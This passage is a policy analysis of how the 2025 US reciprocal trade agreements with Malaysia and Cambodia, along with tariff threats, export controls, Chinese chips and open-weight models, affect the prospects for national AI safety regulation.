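The main texts, as given in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and World Trade Institute's *Cambodia*, compare like this:

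| Subject | Malaysia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| American export controls | Align with all unilateral controls in force | Align case by case, when the United States asks |
| American digital services | No discrimination, but a footnote recognises Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest | No discrimination; no such footnote |
| New digital trade agreements | Consult Washington first if a deal would jeopardise essential American interests | Same |
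| Source code | No forced access, with six exceptions | No forced access, with one exception |
| Labour rights | Protect them, enforce the law and maintain the necessary institutions | Same |
| AI safety | No duty | No duty |

The labour clause shows that American negotiators know how to ask for more than a statute. It requires each country to enforce its labour laws effectively, penalise violations, and create or maintain the institutions needed to do so. A similar clause could have required each country to have a regulator with the power to inspect AI developers. Neither agreement includes one, even though both have a chapter on technology.

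Some of the clauses could make AI rules harder to adopt. Malaysia must admit American goods that meet American or international standards, without adding checks of its own. Because this clause covers goods, it probably would not exempt a chatbot from Malaysian checks, but it might exempt a medical scanner that contains AI. The ban on discrimination could also be read to block a law that applied only to the largest models, since such a law would mostly affect American companies even if it never mentioned their nationality. However, the agreement bans taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact", and the clause on digital services does not contain those words, so Malaysia could argue that a neutral size threshold is allowed.

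Compliance guarantees Malaysia little. If the United States thinks Malaysia has broken any provision, it can act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". It can also impose new tariffs for economic or security reasons even if Malaysia has kept every promise. If Malaysia cooperates on security, the United States "may" consider this when applying its export controls. Thirteen months later it required licences for chips sent to Malaysia anyway, which suggests that q, the chance that compliance brings the benefit, is well below 1.

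The value of the benefit changed too. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court struck down Trump's biggest tariffs, and that in July 2026 the administration announced double-digit tariffs on more than 60 countries under a different law. The administration said those countries did too little to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour. So the United States is willing to punish dozens of countries for weak enforcement of a rule, at least when it also wants the tariffs.

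### Does protecting source code block AI audits?

Software companies guard their source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a trade secret. Trade agreements began to protect it about a decade ago, partly because companies feared that governments would demand the code as a condition of market access and pass it to local competitors.

The two 2025 agreements cover more than source code. Neither country may make an American company provide access to a "technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. Both agreements allow a regulator or court to demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if the regulator or court protects the code from disclosure. Malaysia's agreement also exempts government purchases, financial regulation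 and software for critical infrastructure, and lets the government require changes to code that breaks the law.

Supporters of these clauses argue that the exception gives regulators all the access they need while keeping secrets from competitors. Critics, including consumer groups, reply that it suits a regulator who already suspects a problem. A safety rule would require checks on every powerful model before release, when there is nothing yet to investigate. The words "inspection" and "examination" could cover a routine check of one named model, but they less clearly cover a standing duty on all developers to hand over code. The exception also allows access only by the regulator or a court, so an independent auditor would probably have to work on the regulator's behalf.

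For today's AI, the weights are probably a bigger problem than the code. A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which the ban very likely covers as a "technology" or "proprietary knowledge". The regulator's exception mentions only source code and algorithms, so a Malaysian regulator that insisted on examining a model's weights before allowing its sale might be breaking the agreement. Testers can learn a lot by questioning a model without seeing its weights, and a company would find it harder to call that a forced transfer. The ban would hardly affect incident reporting.

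Neither main text sets up a panel to settle what these words mean. Each side judges for itself whether the other has complied, so a small country would have to worry about how Washington reads them. Washington's view has changed before. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American support for source-code clauses in WTO talks, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

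### Tariff threats

Most of the open American threats concern digital taxes and competition law. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). The next month the EU fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services. Trump announced a trade investigation the following day and predicted a "substantial" tariff and the complete reversal of the fines.

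Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress also wanted an investigation of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Stan notes that the EU is already enforcing that law against ChatGPT.

Such threats can work. In June 2025 Canada cancelled its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The evidence that they work on AI rules is weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. American officials had pressed for looser rules, but so had European companies, and the technical standards that firms needed were late. American pressure was probably one of several reasons for the proposal.

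There is no equally clear case of a government scrapping an AI safety law to avoid a tariff. But few governments have such a law, and a minister who decides not to propose one leaves no record. The pressure did get Malaysia and Cambodia to sign limits on what their future AI regulators could demand from American companies.

A threat like this can cancel out somebody else's condition. Suppose the EU offered a country a benefit for adopting AI safety rules, while the United States might respond to the same rules with a tariff. If T is the damage from the tariff and r is the chance that it happens, the country complies only when

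**p(V − A) > C + rT.**

In the favourable example from earlier, the left side was 50 and the cost of compliance was 30. A 20 per cent chance of a tariff that costs 150 adds another 30 to the right side, so the country no longer complies. This would be true even if the United States never imposed the tariff on anyone.

### The EU regulates the company, not its government

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Gomes explains that the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A safety condition would contain largely the same duties.

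But the Act places no requirements on the developer's home government. A Korean company can sell in France whether or not South Korea has an AI law, as long as the company complies with the Act. The EU's data rules, by contrast, reward a whole country with freer data flows, which gave Japan and South Korea a reason to change their laws. The AI Act offers no such reward, so a government that copies it does so for other reasons.

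Some countries have borrowed from the EU's AI law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, also puts extra duties on high-impact uses and very large models, and it applies to foreign companies. It is milder than the EU law, because its duties for large models begin at 10^26 training calculations, ten times the EU's figure, and the government promised at least a year without fines. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that grades AI systems by risk, as the EU does, but it still needed the lower house's approval.

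Canada, by contrast, moved away from regulating AI. Its government proposed an AI law in 2022 and later revised it to be closer to the European one. The bill died when the prime minister suspended parliament in January 2025, and the next government said it would put less emphasis on regulation. The bill had stalled before Trump returned to office, so American trade pressure did not cause its failure, although that pressure may have made reviving the bill less attractive.

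The Act may have more effect abroad through companies than through foreign legislation. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so people in Jakarta benefit from tests it runs to comply with EU rules. This works only while the company wants European customers, and it misses much of what happens to open-weight models. Gomes points out that smaller models can fall below the threshold for the strictest duties, and that someone can remove a model's safeguards with far too little computing power to count as a new developer under the EU's guidelines.

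### Can a country buy Chinese chips instead?

China's best-known AI chips are Huawei's Ascend series. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the American export control agency, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. Press reports that September said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A shortage of advanced memory could have kept output below this, or new factories could have raised it.

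Huawei's chips are less powerful than their number suggests. On the American measure of total processing performance, the 910C scores about 12,000, roughly three-quarters of the score of Nvidia's H200 and a fifth of the newer B300's. So 600,000 of them would equal about 120,000 B300s. The American draft rule of March 2026 had a special tier for purchases of 200,000 chips or more, so one very large customer could want more computing power than Huawei planned to make in a year. Huawei's main new chip for 2026 was rated at only about 8,000 on the company's roadmap. Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking thousands of chips together, which uses more electricity.

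Few of these chips have reached other countries. In 2025 Huawei reportedly offered a few thousand older ones to customers in the Gulf and Thailand. That May a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The United States had just warned that using certain Huawei chips could break its export rules, even outside China. The warning lowers A, the value of the outside option, without giving the partner anything. A government that buys Chinese chips risks an American penalty as well as getting a slower product.

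The United States still has strong leverage over countries that want to train large models or rent out big data centres. China's development finance could pay for a Chinese data centre, but it can't make up for a shortage of Huawei chips.

### Models that nobody can take back

A country that only wants to use AI is in a much better position. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed American ones, so a country denied a closed model falls behind by some months. This gap does not grow each year, as it does for a country stuck with ageing chips, unless the American lead widens.

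Gomes argues that open-weight models are one of the main ways for poorer countries to get advanced AI. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer AI chips, but a ministry anywhere can download a small model and run it on an ordinary server. The developer has already paid for the training. The cost of running a model that answers as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

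This alternative has limits. A country that runs somebody else's model does not gain the ability to train its own, and the largest open-weight models still need many good chips. Using Chinese models can also be unpopular. In November 2026 the Indian company Sarvam faced a backlash for offering them on its platform, according to a headline in Business Standard. Even so, threatening to withhold American models would be a weak way to make a country adopt safety rules, except perhaps for a few specialised uses where being a few months behind is dangerous.

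### Use the leverage now, or save it?

Some argue that the United States should ask for safety rules soon, while countries still need its chips, because Chinese factories will improve and a government that has already filled its data centres has less to lose. Others argue that every condition sends customers looking for another supplier. Gomes expects restrictions without a supervised alternative to push users towards smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can check what they do. He also cites DeepSeek R1, a strong open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite severe limits on its access to chips.

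Invented numbers help separate the two claims. Suppose the gap V − A is 60 today and shrinks by 5 a year as Chinese chips improve. Using a condition makes buyers look elsewhere, so the gap then shrinks by 15 a year instead of 5. If compliance costs 20 and p is 0.5, the condition works only while the gap is above 40.

| Year | Gap if the condition starts in year 1 | Gap if the condition starts in year 4 |
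|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 (not used) |
| 2 | 45 | 55 (not used) |
| 3 | 30 | 50 (not used) |
| 4 | 15 | 45 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 |

Using the leverage speeds up its loss, but a supplier that starts at once still gets two years of compliance, compared with one if it waits. Waiting makes sense only if the supplier will have something better to ask for later. That may be true for AI, because there is no agreed standard for judging a regulator. A supplier that acts early should ask for things that will outlast its leverage, such as a law and a regulator with its own income.

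It is uncertain how much a safety condition would speed up the loss. China is building its chip industry mainly because the United States restricts sales to China, and it would continue whether or not Malaysia had to set up an AI regulator. The condition could still bring Huawei more foreign customers. Governments are also likely to react more to unpredictable rules than to demanding ones, so a published safety test with a firm promise of chips might reassure them.

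### Would China back a shared condition?

If China applied the same condition to its own exports, a country would gain very little by refusing American terms. China's official position makes such a condition possible but not likely. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and for keeping AI under human control. But it also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 China published an action plan on AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, to help share AI with developing countries.

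A club of American allies that denied chips to badly regulated countries would be the kind of group China says it opposes. It would also create customters for Huawei, so China would have a commercial reason to undercut it as well as a principled one. A standard that China helped write through the United Nations would fit its statements better. China already requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many chatbots to the public, so it does not object in principle to official checks before release. But those checks are partly about political content, and the two governments would have to agree on a list of dangers that left it out.

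Even if China agreed to a common standard, it might not enforce it against friendly countries. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. China argued that an earlier agreement covered the new reactors.

To join a shared condition on chips, China would only have to refuse some export sales, and it has few chips to export anyway. To join one on models, it would have to stop its companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models, or at least make them test those models before publishing. Once the weights are public, neither China nor the United States can withdraw them from a country that ignores the rules.
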